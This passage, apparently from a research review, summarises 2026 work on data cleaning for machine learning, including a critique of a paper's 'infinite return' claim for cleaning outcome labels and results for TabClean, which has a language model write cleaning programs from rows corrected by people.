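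The value of a record can also change as a model learns. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) notes that images that are difficult for a model may be duplicates, have wrong labels, or be unhelpful at its current stage. Typical images may help more early in training and unusual ones later.

*From Garbage to Gold* (2026) argues that a limited cleaning budget should go to the outcomes a model learns to predict, rather than to its inputs. If many inputs reflect the same underlying facts, the model can compensate for errors in some by using the others. But if the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong, the model learns to reproduce those errors. The argument is theoretical, and its claim that the return on cleaning outcomes is "infinite" can't hold in general. In the loan example, correcting the outcome at $200,000 changes nothing, while correcting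 an income near the cutoff could change many decisions.

Checks can be more useful if a program can apply what they reveal to the rest of the data. *TabClean* (2026) has a language model write a cleaning program from a small set of rows corrected by people. Choosing these rows to cover the main kinds of error gave an average F1 score of 0.91, and doubling their number added little. A random 1% of rows gave only 0.77, mainly because it included just ten rows from a table of hospital data and missed many of the columns with errors. On a much larger table of tax data, 1% was 2,000 rows, and the random sample worked almost perfectly.
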